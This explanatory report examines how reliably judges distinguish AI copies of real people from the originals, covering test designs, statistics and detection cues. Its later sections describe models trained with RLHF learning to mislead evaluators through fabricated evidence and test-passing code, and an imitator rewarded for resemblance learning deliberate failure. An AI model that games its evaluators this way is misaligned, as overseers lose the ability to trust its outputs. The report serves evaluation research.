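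On this question, the experts favoured the copy because its answer sounded more like Dennett's published position than his own answer did. Judges who know a corpus well will compare answers with it, and they may reject the person's own answer because it is new. This is a serious problem for a laboratory that wants to use a copy of a researcher on problems her writing doesn't cover. If her real response to a new problem departs from what she has written, her colleagues may prefer a copy that keeps to her old views.

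On free will, eight experts chose Dennett's answer and eleven chose a machine answer that began by distinguishing types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. The researchers describe this as a standard point among philosophers who think free will is compatible with a world governed by physical causes. Dennett was a prominent member of that group, so he could plausibly have given the answer, but so could many others. The experts were choosing the answer most typical of his position, which need not be the one he would give.

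Nine of the copy's 40 answers convinced no expert. One of them compared treating animals humanely with treating a stone well, and experts gave it an average of 1.20 on the scale from 1 to 5. They gave the same score to an answer that called consciousness one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe. The paid participants rated that answer at 3.59. A reader who doesn't know the original would struggle to spot an answer like that. A laboratory with nobody who knew the researcher's work might act on an answer as bad as the one about the stone and attribute it to her.

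The researchers also checked whether the model was reciting Dennett's texts. They compared its answers, 3,240 words in total, with those texts and found 21 matching strings of six or more words, nearly all of them book titles or stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question". A commercial plagiarism checker found no passages resembling the training texts. The model was therefore writing new sentences, though these could still restate views Dennett had already expressed.

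*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* treats the judges' errors as an indirect measure of how good the answers were. The researchers say the experiment was not a Turing test, because judges could not ask follow-up questions. They assume that experts would have reliably told the model from Dennett in a proper conversation. They write that the model has no Dennettian opinions about consciousness, God or animal suffering, and that some of its answers were far from anything he would endorse. They also warn that students might consult such a model instead of reading the author and take its answers for his. The study therefore gives no grounds for thinking that training on a person's writings transfers the person's judgment.

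### Copies of friends

The more recent tests copied private individuals from their messages, and the judges were people who knew them. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) copied 12 people and recruited 114 judges who had some prior acquaintance with them. In each chat, a judge talked for three minutes with one partner, either the real person or a copy, and then rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). Some chats started from general topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others from personal ones, such as a favourite holiday. Judges learned the truth after each chat, so they could improve over time.

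The researchers compared eight ways of building a copy. Three gave a large commercial model a sample of the person's chats and summaries of past messages in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed as the real person in 5 percent of its chats, OpenAI's o1 in 12.5 percent and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25 percent. The best copy used a much smaller model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), fine-tuned on the person's message history and given a memory system. It passed in 44 percent of chats. The real people passed in 71 percent, so their acquaintances took them for machines in nearly three chats out of ten.

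This ranking does not follow reasoning ability, so a laboratory that chose among candidate copies by their pass rates in such a test could easily pick one of the weaker reasoners. OpenAI built o1 to work through difficult problems before answering, yet it passed less than a third as often as a small model trained on someone's texts. A three-minute exchange about pizza toppings gave o1 no opportunity to use its strengths.

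The results also suggest that access to facts about the person's life contributed little to the best copy's overall pass rate. Fine-tuning on the full message history, with no memory system, gave a pass rate of 42 percent. Adding a memory system, which summarized up to 11 years of messages into events and themes and looked up the relevant ones, raised the rate by about two percentage points, well within the margin of error. Ratings rose somewhat in chats about personal topics.

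Shi and colleagues also report that a model fine-tuned on 500 examples could outdo the best prompted model. The figures are 25.4 and 25.0 percent, each with a standard error of about four points, so they are better described as equal. Matching a much larger commercial model with so little data is still notable.

Guo and colleagues copied one volunteer by five methods and found that strangers and acquaintances ranked the copies differently. The strangers failed to recognise the volunteer's real replies and significantly preferred those of one copy, an ordinary model without fine-tuning that could look up the volunteer's old messages. The acquaintances ranked copies of this type lowest. They most liked the copies that combined fine-tuning with looking up old messages, though even the best of these did significantly worse than the real replies. If the testers had used only strangers, they would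 have chosen the wrong copy and overestimated it.

Guo and colleagues also compared the methods across types of prompt. Fine-tuning helped most in everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter. Looking up old messages helped most with questions about opinions and preferences. A builder can therefore improve a copy's style and its store of the person's stated views separately, but an overall score combines the two.

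The study was small, and all five copies used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The gap the acquaintances detected might shrink with a better model.

### Friends as impostors

Wellyanto and colleagues needed to know how well friends play the Personal Imitation Game before adding a machine. In 30 rounds among people who knew one another, the interrogator picked the real target 17 times (57 percent), which is too close to half to show that interrogators could do better than chance. They were still confident, rating their confidence at 72 out of 100 on average when they were wrong and 86 when they were right.

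The researchers then built a copy of the paper's lead author. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a 2,400-word autobiography, the results of a personality questionnaire and a description of his writing habits. For each reply, the system also searched an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations and added the 50 most relevant extracts to the prompt. They did not fine-tune the model. Twenty of his friends and colleagues, who had known him for two to thirteen years, took part without being told that one of the players was a machine.

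In ten rounds, the copy played against a friend impersonating the author. The interrogators believed that one of the two players was the author, and they chose the copy seven times. In another twenty rounds, the author played against his copy, and interrogators chose the author thirteen times. With so few rounds, neither result differs detectably from a coin toss. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for larger studies, that the copy passes as the author more convincingly than his friends do but less convincingly than he does himself.

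The conditions also differed between the two sets of rounds. When the author played, he had to keep up two conversations at once, whereas each instance of the copy handled only one. This may have made him less like himself. But every interrogator in those rounds had already read the copy's messages in an earlier round, and half of them had spent that round impersonating the author, which may have made the copy easier to recognise. It isn't known which effect was larger.

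Hiding the machine's involvement from the interrogators probably helped the copy too. They thought they were choosing between two people, so they might have mistaken a stilted message for a friend's clumsy imitation. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player could have been an AI, only six of the twenty said they had suspected it. Colleagues who test a copied researcher would normally know that one set of answers comes from a machine, so they should be harder to fool.

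### Comparing the results

These percentages come from different formats, so they need converting before they can be compared. Suppose that on each question the Dennett experts either recognised the real answer or guessed blindly. To be right 51 percent of the time, they would have had to recognise it on a little under 40 percent of the questions. With only two answers to choose from, they would then have been right about 69 percent of the time.

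In the test by Shi and colleagues, judges accepted the real person in 71 percent of chats and the best copy in 44 percent. That is an advantage of about 0.26, which corresponds to judges correctly identifying the real person 63 percent of the time in a pair test. Both conversions are rough, but they allow a comparison with pair tests.

| Test | System | Result as reported | Approximate accuracy with two answers |
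|---|---|---|---|
| Colby and Hilf, psychiatrists | PARRY | 51% right, two transcripts | 51% |
| *Validation*, psychiatrists | RANDOM-PARRY | 49% right, two transcripts | 49% |
| *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, experts | GPT-3, fine-tuned | 51% right, five answers | 69% |
| Shi and colleagues, acquaintances | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, with memory | 71% of real people and 44% of copies accepted | 63% |
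| Wellyanto and colleagues, friends | Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 65% right, two players | 65% |

The crudest systems scored best. Judges did no better than guessing only against PARRY, which chose its sentences from lists, and RANDOM-PARRY, which chose them at random. Against the far more capable language models, judges were right about two times out of three. The difference must come mostly from the tests. Colby's judges read transcripts of an imaginary patient they could not question, while the later judges knew the people or the work being copied. A pass rate therefore depends on the judges and the questions as well as the system, and it can't be applied to a different test.

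All the language models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and Wellyanto and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of one generation of models. Copies built on 2026 models would probably be harder to spot, so the two-in-three figure should not reassure anyone who worries about impersonation. Part of any improvement would come from the stronger base model, which writes better and knows more whoever it is imitating, and not from better copying of the person.

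To separate the two, testers would need a control copy built without the person's data, and none of the four studies of copied individuals included one. All eight systems that Shi and colleagues tested had the person's messages in some form, as did all five in the study by Guo and colleagues. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser did not include answers from an ordinary GPT-3 in their test. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge the missing control and say that a version working from a prompt alone could plausibly explain much of what they saw.

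None of these studies copied a working scientist and had colleagues judge the copy's decisions about research. The Dennett test comes closest, since its judges were specialists and its questions concerned Dennett's professional work. But those questions prompted him to state positions, and his longest answer was 122 words. In that space he could say whether a robot could have beliefs, but he could hardly show how he would choose between two lines of research or find the flaw in an unfamiliar argument.

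## How much does "judges did no better than chance" establish?

When Wellyanto and colleagues had a man's friends choose between him and his copy, the friends chose him in 13 of 20 rounds. That result is statistically compatible with guessing, but also with friends who can pick out the real man four times in five, so it doesn't settle whether the copy is hard to tell from him.

If every friend had tossed a coin, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would occur in 26 percent of such experiments. This is the p-value, 0.26, and researchers conventionally claim to have ruled out guessing only when it is below 0.05. A high p-value means that the data would be unsurprising if the judges were guessing, but it isn't the probability that they were guessing.

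A confidence interval shows which other accuracies would fit the data. Wellyanto and colleagues used Wilson's formula for a proportion:

interval = [p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share of correct choices (0.65), n is the number of rounds (20) and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The interval is (0.746 ± 0.230)/1.192, or about 43 to 82 percent.

Small tests therefore make it easier for the copy to pass. With 20 rounds, judges have to be right at least 15 times before the p-value falls below 0.05. Judges whose true accuracy was 65 percent would get that many right only about a quarter of the time, so the copy would "pass" about three quarters of the time. Wellyanto and colleagues don't claim such a pass. They say their study could detect only large effects, and that doing better than a friend is a different claim from being indistinguishable from the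 author.

### Testing for equivalence

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on non-significance alone. An experiment on a sample can show that judges' accuracy is close to 50 percent, provided the testers say beforehand what counts as close, but it can't show that their accuracy is exactly 50 percent.

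Lakens recommends a procedure from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. In a pair test, the testers might choose a margin of 5 percentage points on either side of chance. They test the hypothesis that the judges' true accuracy is 45 percent or lower and the hypothesis that it is 55 percent or higher. If they can reject both at the 5 percent level, they can conclude that the true accuracy lies in between. Equivalently, they can check whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval falls between 45 and 55 percent.

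The lower limit matters because judges who choose the copy as the real person 70 percent of the time can tell the two apart, but are wrong about which is which. The Dennett experts made this mistake when they preferred an answer closer to his published views.

A result can differ significantly from chance and still fall within the margin, as 52 percent correct in 10,000 judgments would. Lakens calls a result undetermined when it neither differs significantly from chance nor falls within the margin. The 13 correct choices in 20 are undetermined because their 90 percent interval runs from about 47 to 80 percent.

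SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics package, gives a formula for how many judgments such a test needs. When the true accuracy is 50 percent and the margin is the same on both sides, it reduces to:

N = 0.25 × [(z₁ + z₂)/margin]²

z₁ is 1.645 for tests at the 5 percent level, and z₂ is 1.282 for an 80 percent chance of success. A margin of 5 percentage points then requires 0.25 × (2.927/0.05)², or 857 judgments.

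| Margin around 50% | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 3,426 |
| 5 points | 857 |
| 10 points | 215 |
| 15 points | 96 |

These figures are for a copy that is perfectly indistinguishable. If judges are really right 52 percent of the time, it takes about 1,700 judgments to show that their accuracy is within 5 points of chance.

The laboratory's ten colleagues each judge thirty pairs of answers, which gives 300 judgments. If they were all independent, that would be enough for a margin of 10 points. With a margin of 5 points, even a perfect copy would have only about a 7 percent chance of passing. The limit of 0.05 on the judges' advantage is stricter still. It corresponds to 2.5 points in a pair test and would require more than ten times as many judgments.

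Turing's own standard, which compares the machine with human impostors, requires even more data because the testers have to estimate two success rates. Lakens's tables imply that they would need about 430 rounds with the machine and 430 with human impostors to show that the rates are within 10 percentage points of each other.

Choosing the margin is harder than doing the calculation. In medicine, researchers can base it on what patients report. For back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale, *Making 'null effects' informative* treats 9 millimetres as the smallest difference that matters, because that is the change at which patients report feeling slightly better. Nobody has established a similar figure for copied researchers. When there is no such benchmark, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably detect. This is reasonable for exploratory psychology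 but a poor rule for a laboratory about to rely on a copy, because a tester who could afford only a small sample would get a wider margin and so an easier test.

### Converting between formats

The same percentage correct also means different things in different formats. Judges who choose among five answers can be wrong half the time and still be good at recognising the original.

Signal detection theory, which engineers first worked out for radar and psychologists later applied to perception, offers a way to convert. Suppose that each answer gives the judge an impression of how much it sounds like the original, and that the impression can be written as a number. These numbers follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. They average 0 for the copy's answers and d′ (pronounced "d-prime") for the original's, and the judge picks the answer with the highest number. With M answers, the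 probability of a correct choice is:

P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(M−1) dx

In this formula, φ(x − d′) describes how likely the original's answer is to make an impression of strength x, and Φ(x)^(M−1) is the probability that each of the copy's answers makes a weaker one.

Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, solved this equation numerically. For 51 percent correct among five answers, their table gives a d′ of 1.05. A simple approximation from Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, agrees, since Φ((1.05 − 1.022)/1.226) is 0.51. With two answers, the formula becomes Φ(d′/√2), so the same judge would be correct 77 percent of the time. The table below shows how this judge would do in other formats.

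| Answers shown | Right by guessing | Right with d′ = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 77% |
| 3 | 33% | 65% |
| 4 | 25% | 57% |
| 5 | 20% | 51% |
| 6 | 17% | 47% |

The Dennett experts' 51 percent is therefore equivalent to about 77 percent in a pair test. The lower estimate of 69 percent comes from assuming that an expert either recognises the answer or guesses blindly. Signal detection also accounts for weak impressions, which help more when there are fewer wrong answers.

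The same theory covers tests in which judges accept or reject one answer at a time. R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* gives d′ as the normal score for the original's acceptance rate minus that for the copy's. The acceptance rates of 71 and 44 percent that Shi and colleagues reported give a d′ of about 0.70, which corresponds to 69 percent correct in a pair test. The earlier estimate of 63 percent was lower because it assumed that judges rate each answer separately. Someone who sees both answers together can compare two that each seem acceptable.

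These conversions all assume that impressions of the copy and the original vary equally, that the impressions are independent, and that judges have no bias such as favoring the first answer on the page. The Dennett data fit these assumptions only roughly. On the robot question, 19 of the 20 wrong choices went to two of the four machine answers, so the machine answers were not equally convincing. A converted percentage is accurate enough to show that 51 percent among five answers is far from a pass, but not to rank two copies whose scores differ by a few points.

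### Judges, questions and originals

The sample sizes above also assume that the judgments are independent. The laboratory's 300 judgments come from ten people reading the same thirty pairs, so they contain much less information than 300 independent ones would.

Some judges are better than others. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, the experts' scores out of ten had a standard deviation of 2.16. If all the experts had been equally skilled and every choice independent, it would have been about 1.58. The actual variance is 1.87 times the variance expected in that case, so the 250 choices give about as much information as 134 independent ones.

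The loss grows with the number of questions each judge answers. Statisticians estimate it with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. The Dennett figures imply a ρ of about 0.10. If the researcher's colleagues vary as much, the design effect for thirty judgments each is about 3.8, and the laboratory's 300 judgments are only as informative as about 80 independent ones, too few even for a margin of 15 points.

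Judges who read the same pair of answers also tend to agree. Suppose the copy is perfect, but on each question one of the two answers happens to sound more like the researcher, and all ten colleagues choose it. That answer is equally likely to be hers or the copy's, so the ten choices on each question amount to one coin toss, and the whole test amounts to thirty tosses.

The Dennett study's 95 percent interval for the experts' accuracy, 42 to 60 percent, treats the experts as a sample but the ten questions as fixed. Accuracy ranged from 20 percent on the robot question to 80 percent on the one about Chalmers. Treating the questions as a sample of those the researchers might have asked widens the interval to at least 36 to 66 percent, based on the published rates. The experts still did better than the 20 percent expected from guessing, but their accuracy on another ten questions is much less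 certain than the published interval suggests.

More judges would not have helped much. The interval for the 302 blog readers is already less than five points wide, but they all saw the same ten questions. To learn how a copy does on questions in general, testers should show each judge different questions. But the original would then have to answer all of them, which takes up the time the laboratory is trying to save her.

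Testing a method on one person gives a sample of one, however many judges and questions the test uses. This doesn't matter if the laboratory only wants to know about its copy of this researcher, but it matters a great deal if a company tests its method on her and then sells copies of other people. Even a conclusive success with her would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only the possibility that the method fails on more than 95 percent of people. Twelve successes with twelve people would still be consistent with it failing on about one person in five. The Dennett researchers doubted that his prose was unusually easy to imitate, but left later studies to determine whether their result would hold for other philosophers.

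### What an average can hide

If judges can't tell the copy from the researcher on 90 percent of questions but recognise it every time on the other 10 percent, their overall accuracy is 55 percent, right at the edge of a 5-point margin around chance. With a 10-point margin, they could recognise the copy every time on 20 percent of questions.

Opposite errors can also cancel out. Judges who are right 80 percent of the time on half the questions and 20 percent of the time on the rest average 50 percent. They would usually identify the copy on the first half, but on the second they would usually mistake the copy's answer for the researcher's. The accuracy of the experts in the Dennett test varied about this much between questions, although chance in that test was 20 percent.

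Showing several machine answers together can hide failures in another way. The Dennett copy gave four answers to each question, and it fooled an expert if any one of them seemed more convincing than Dennett's own. A terrible answer therefore didn't count against it as long as another was good. The nine machine answers that no expert chose had an average rating of 1.68 out of 5 for how much they sounded like him. Someone who asked the copy a question once would get a single answer, with no better one to choose instead.

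Rare failures may not appear in a short test. If the copy fails badly on one question in fifty, more than half of random thirty-question tests will include no such question. Even if a test of thirty questions shows no bad failures, the true failure rate could be almost one in ten. Lowering that upper limit to one in a hundred would take about 300 questions without a bad failure.

### Reporting a pass

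A report that a copy passed should give the number of correct choices, the total number of choices, and the numbers of judges, questions and originals. It should describe the test format and give the accuracy expected from guessing. It should also state what margin the testers chose, why, and whether they chose it before seeing the data. The 90 percent interval should allow for variation among both judges and questions.

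The testers should publish the judges' accuracy on each question, and both answers to any question on which the judges did unusually well or badly. A specialist can then check whether the judges noticed a first name, as some did in the Dennett study, or a bad argument. The testers should also report the same judges' accuracy against a control copy.

The conclusion should be no broader than the samples. For example, a laboratory with good data might write that specialists in the person's field, given ten minutes per pair of answers, pick out the person's answer between 46 and 54 percent of the time on questions drawn from a stated list.

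## What do judges go by, and can they check the reasoning?

A null result is stronger evidence if the judges spent their ten minutes on each pair weighing the arguments rather than comparing sentence lengths. When several research groups asked judges how they decided, most of the reasons were about how the answers sounded, and very few were about whether the answers were right.

### The cues judges report

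After the all-human rounds of the Personal Imitation Game, Wellyanto and colleagues interviewed each group of three players and sorted what they said into twelve kinds of signal. Most groups mentioned word choice, character habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of conscientiousness and extraversion. Groups rarely mentioned values and preferences, the signals closest to research judgment, although every round was about making a plan.

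The players' messages averaged seven words, which left little room for reasoning. The interviews also covered the cues players used to imitate someone and those they used to catch an imitator. Wellyanto and colleagues call their analysis of these cues exploratory and did not check which cues were associated with correct guesses.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, made that comparison in 1,023 games where the machine posed as a generic human. Each interrogator had five minutes to chat with a person and a machine on a split screen, then said which was the person and why. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 percent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, including questions about current events. The reasons they gave most often were linguistic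 style (27 percent) and the flow of the conversation (23 percent).

Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a standard trick like telling the machine to ignore its instructions, but few did either. They also tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because the witness lacked knowledge. One interrogator explained that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know".

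The strongest evidence that style decided these games is the effect of changing the prompt. With minimal instructions, interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 36 percent of games. When the prompt told the same model to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, the figure rose to 73 percent. The new prompt changed the model's manner but didn't improve its ability to reason. GPT-4o with minimal instructions scored 21 percent, about the same as the 23 percent for ELIZA, Weizenbaum's keyword program from the 1960s.

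Interrogators still often mistook models for humans in longer conversations. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in a repeat with fifteen-minute games, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent, but ELIZA only 17 percent. LLaMa had scored 65 percent with similar participants in the five-minute games, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little.

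These interrogators were free to ask anything, and most chose questions that a well-prompted model can easily answer. A researcher's colleagues, however, would presumably ask her about research instead of her weekend.

### What skilled detectors notice

Some people are very good at spotting machine text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to label articles as human or machine-written. Half of the 300 articles were real, and language models wrote the other half from the real articles' titles and subtitles. Four of the freelancers did not use language models for writing. In the first batch of 60 articles, they flagged 57 percent of the machine articles and about 52 percent of the human ones as machine-written. This was close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The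 other five often used such models in their writing work, and their majority vote was wrong about one article in 300.

The five readers' explanations mentioned vocabulary 53 percent of the time, sentence structure 36 percent, grammar and punctuation 25 percent and originality 24 percent. The readers had learned which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and that models often list things in threes. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because it did not seem to matter much to these readers. They could almost always tell who wrote an article without having to check whether it was true.

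Judges like these could identify a copy even if it makes exactly the recommendations the researcher would make. This weakens the earlier argument that failing a test is more informative than passing it, because that argument assumed that copies with her judgment would pass 90 percent of the time. Suppose instead that skilled judges detect 90 percent of the copies that have her judgment and 95 percent of those that don't. A laboratory that initially saw a 10 percent chance that its copy had her judgment would still put that chance at about 9.5 percent after the copy failed.

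The readers also relied on different cues. One noticed that the models kept naming people Emily and Sarah, while another looked for unnatural quotations. A third took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and caught only five of the 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro. Russell and colleagues then gave o1-pro a guide to avoiding detection, compiled from the readers' lists of clues. The third reader missed all 30 new articles, but the majority vote was still perfect. A laboratory should therefore choose judges who notice different things, and look at each judge's results separately.

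A polished answer can make a copy seem more or less human, depending on who reads it. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) notes that judges in earlier studies treated fluency both as a sign of a human and as a sign of a machine. In the study by Russell and colleagues, inexperienced readers expected people to write more grammatically than models, while experienced readers had learned to expect the opposite.

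### Language models as judges

Language models can now do this job too. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) defined a text's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims and organization, and its prose as the words used to say it. When asked who had supplied each in 36,427 documents, three leading models were right about the prose 94 to 95 percent of the time and about the ideas 89 to 90 percent.

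The most relevant texts are stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas, because judges can't use the prose to tell where the ideas came from. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as a machine's in 98 percent of these stories, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30 percent. Evidently some judges, but not all, can identify the source from content alone.

Claude Fable 5.2 also named the reviewer of 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Because a peer review is a piece of research judgment, the model may have recognised how each reviewer judges papers, but it may equally have recognised favourite phrases or standard complaints. Desai and colleagues found that success depended on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen, which fits either explanation. A judge's ability to name the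 source of an idea also doesn't show that the idea is good.

One of their checks also casts doubt on the reasons that judges give. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before language models were common as proof that a text was human. Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026 and ran the model again. At most four of its 190 verdicts on prose changed, and at most four on ideas, no more than when they repeated the original prompt. The dates it cited therefore had almost no effect on its verdicts.

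People may be no better at explaining themselves. The interviews and questionnaires described above record what judges believed they were doing, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what influenced them. A more reliable method is to change one feature and see whether the verdicts change, as Jones and Bergen did with the persona prompt.

### What it costs to check an answer

Research advice is seldom much easier to check than to come up with. It differs in this from factoring a large number, where a colleague can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Suppose the researcher's method for detecting deception works on one language model but fails on a newer one, and the question is what to do next. One answer is to rerun the old experiment with the new model's data format, and the other is to train a new detector.

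To decide which advice is sounder, a colleague has to work out what could have caused the failure, which causes each experiment would rule out, and whether anyone has already run either one. That is most of the work of answering the question from scratch. Even then, the colleague may have to run both experiments to learn which was better.

Suppose the researcher needs two hours to think through each question, and a colleague needs as long to check each answer properly. Thirty pairs contain sixty answers, so each colleague needs 120 hours, and a panel of ten needs 1,200 in total. At ten minutes a pair, the panel needs 50 hours in total. Showing that accuracy is within 5 points of chance takes 857 independent judgments, which at four hours a pair would require about 3,400 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work. A laboratory that wants good statistics will be under strong pressure to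 use quick judgments.

A judge with ten minutes can still check whether an answer is clear, mentions the right literature and sounds confident. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite earlier findings that people evaluating model answers often take such shortcuts and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long-winded. They then tested what happens when developers train a model on this kind of approval.

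In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, usually using an automatic score that predicts that approval. Wen and colleagues applied RLHF to two small language models. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote computer programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

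The training made the models more convincing but hardly any more correct. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward. In question answering, training with one of the rewards raised evaluators' approval of wrong answers from 41 to 65 percent. After that training, evaluators made the wrong decision 58.5 percent of the time, while guessing between the two options would have been wrong 50 percent of the time. Approval of wrong programs rose from 30 to 48 percent.

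The evaluators put in as much effort after the training as before, using the full three minutes on the passages both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained one's. But the models made different kinds of mistakes after the training. The question-answering model invented more persuasive evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model produced code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded answers for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the damage came from rewarding answers for seeming correct.

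The experiment shows that careful people can become worse than chance at recognising a wrong answer, but it doesn't give an error rate for a researcher's colleagues. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators were not specialists. The colleagues would know far more about her field, but they would also be judging harder material, without the answer key that let Wen et al. count the mistakes.

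The colleagues are judging whether an answer is hers, not whether it is correct. But people who respect her will tend to assume that the argument that seems better is hers. If the copy gives a bad but persuasive argument and she gives a sound but hesitant one, they could mistake the copy's answer for hers.

### Training a copy to pass

The builder of a copy could also train it on the judges' verdicts, rewarding it whenever they take its answer for hers. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains how a reward for resemblance can produce something useless. Christiano considers an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He thinks this has a real safety advantage, since the system should never do anything that the user wouldn't do. But problems arise when the system can't match the user exactly, which he expects to be usual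 in any complicated task.

Christiano's example is a robot learning to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. Anyone who sees a slow success knows it was the robot, while a collapse might have been the person. He argues that, by many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. But its owner wants it to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does.

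How bad this is depends on the measure. The advantage, as defined earlier, is 0.95 both for a robot that always fails and for one that fails 5 percent of the time and otherwise stacks slowly, so the two are equally easy to detect. That measure therefore doesn't favor failure, but it also doesn't reward the second robot for stacking the blocks in 95 percent of its attempts.

A copy of a researcher could face the same choice. Suppose she usually finds the flaw in a bad argument at once, but one time in twenty she says she would need to see the data. The copy can't spot flaws the way she does, but it can find many of them by working through a list of checks that she would never write out. Her colleagues would recognise the list as the copy's work, but they could mistake a request for the data for hers. If the builder rewards the copy for passing as her, it will learn to ask for the data, and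 the laboratory will lose the useful checks.

Something similar happened in Jones and Bergen's games. In an exploratory study, they tried five prompts and seven models and kept the combinations that did best, including the prompt for the slangy introvert. Selecting for passing favoured a character who could plausibly not know things. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen attributes the models' success to making the kinds of mistakes people make rather than displaying knowledge.

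Christiano's post doesn't discuss which features an imitator would learn first, but it would probably learn style first. Suppose judges can pick her answer 70 percent of the time because the copy's paragraphs are too long. Once the builder has fixed those, judges can still pick hers 52 percent of the time because the copy's recommendations are wrong. The builder needs about 50 independent judgments for an 80 percent chance of detecting the first problem, and about 4,900 for the second. A training process that learns from the same judgments will likewise get a clear signal to shorten the paragraphs long before it gets one to improve the recommendations, and a model with limited capacity may have little left for the second task.

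Most of the copies tested so far learned from the person's texts, not from judges' verdicts. This training has a similar bias, because it rewards a model for predicting each word. In a 300-word answer, a single word may show whether the person chose a large experiment or a small one. A model can predict nearly all the other words well without knowing which experiment the person would choose.

A judge who keeps learning could counteract this. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of Christiano's posts, describes a method in which one program learns to tell an expert from every strategy the imitator has tried so far. The imitator then looks for a strategy that the program will classify as the expert's, and the two steps repeat. Once a copy had fixed its paragraphs, the program would have to find another difference, and after enough rounds it might detect differences in the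 recommendations.

A classifier would learn to judge the reasoning only if it could evaluate recommendations, which again requires the effort of checking them, and only if it had no easier cues. The robot can never stack blocks in three seconds, so a classifier could always identify it by its slowness alone.

Christiano suggests rewarding the system for achieving what the person intended instead of for exact imitation, for example by having a rater score how well it does. A rater could ignore the robot's speed and check that the blocks are stacked. But a rater of research advice would need to recognise a good recommendation, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how a model can exploit a rater who can't.

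### Could colleagues sense a wrong judgment?

People who have worked with someone for years often know that she wouldn't propose a certain experiment, even when they can't yet say why. If so, the cues they report will leave out some of what they know, and a short time limit may matter less than the time needed for a full check suggests. Their failure to tell a model from her would then be evidence about the model's judgment after all.

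There is some support for this. Many interrogators in the games that Jones and Bergen ran gave no reason beyond a feeling that they could "just tell". In the Personal Imitation Game, the gap in confidence between right and wrong guesses would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.028), as one would expect if some judges had picked up on something real. The evidence is weak because the thirty rounds came from only ten groups and the calculation treats the rounds as independent.

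But a misplaced comma could make a judge feel that an answer isn't hers, and the judge couldn't easily tell that the comma was the cause. Closeness doesn't guarantee a better sense of someone either. Among the ten groups that Wellyanto and colleagues studied, interrogators in the closest group were wrong in all three rounds, while those in the next two closest were right in all three. Close friends are better impostors as well as better judges. Colleagues' sense of her, built on her past views, can also mislead them, as it misled the Dennett experts on the robot question.

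A laboratory could test whether its judges have this ability by planting errors. It would take some of the researcher's unpublished answers and write a second version of each, with supporting reasons, that recommends something she confirms she would reject. Someone else would then rewrite both versions in the same plain prose, and her colleagues would say which recommendation was hers, without having to explain their choice.

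If the colleagues chose correctly well above half the time, they would be responding to content. The laboratory should give the same pairs to specialists who don't know her. If the specialists did equally well, the colleagues might just be recognising good research, which is useful but doesn't show that they know *her* judgment. The most informative pairs would be ones where both recommendations are defensible and only someone who knows her could say which she would choose.

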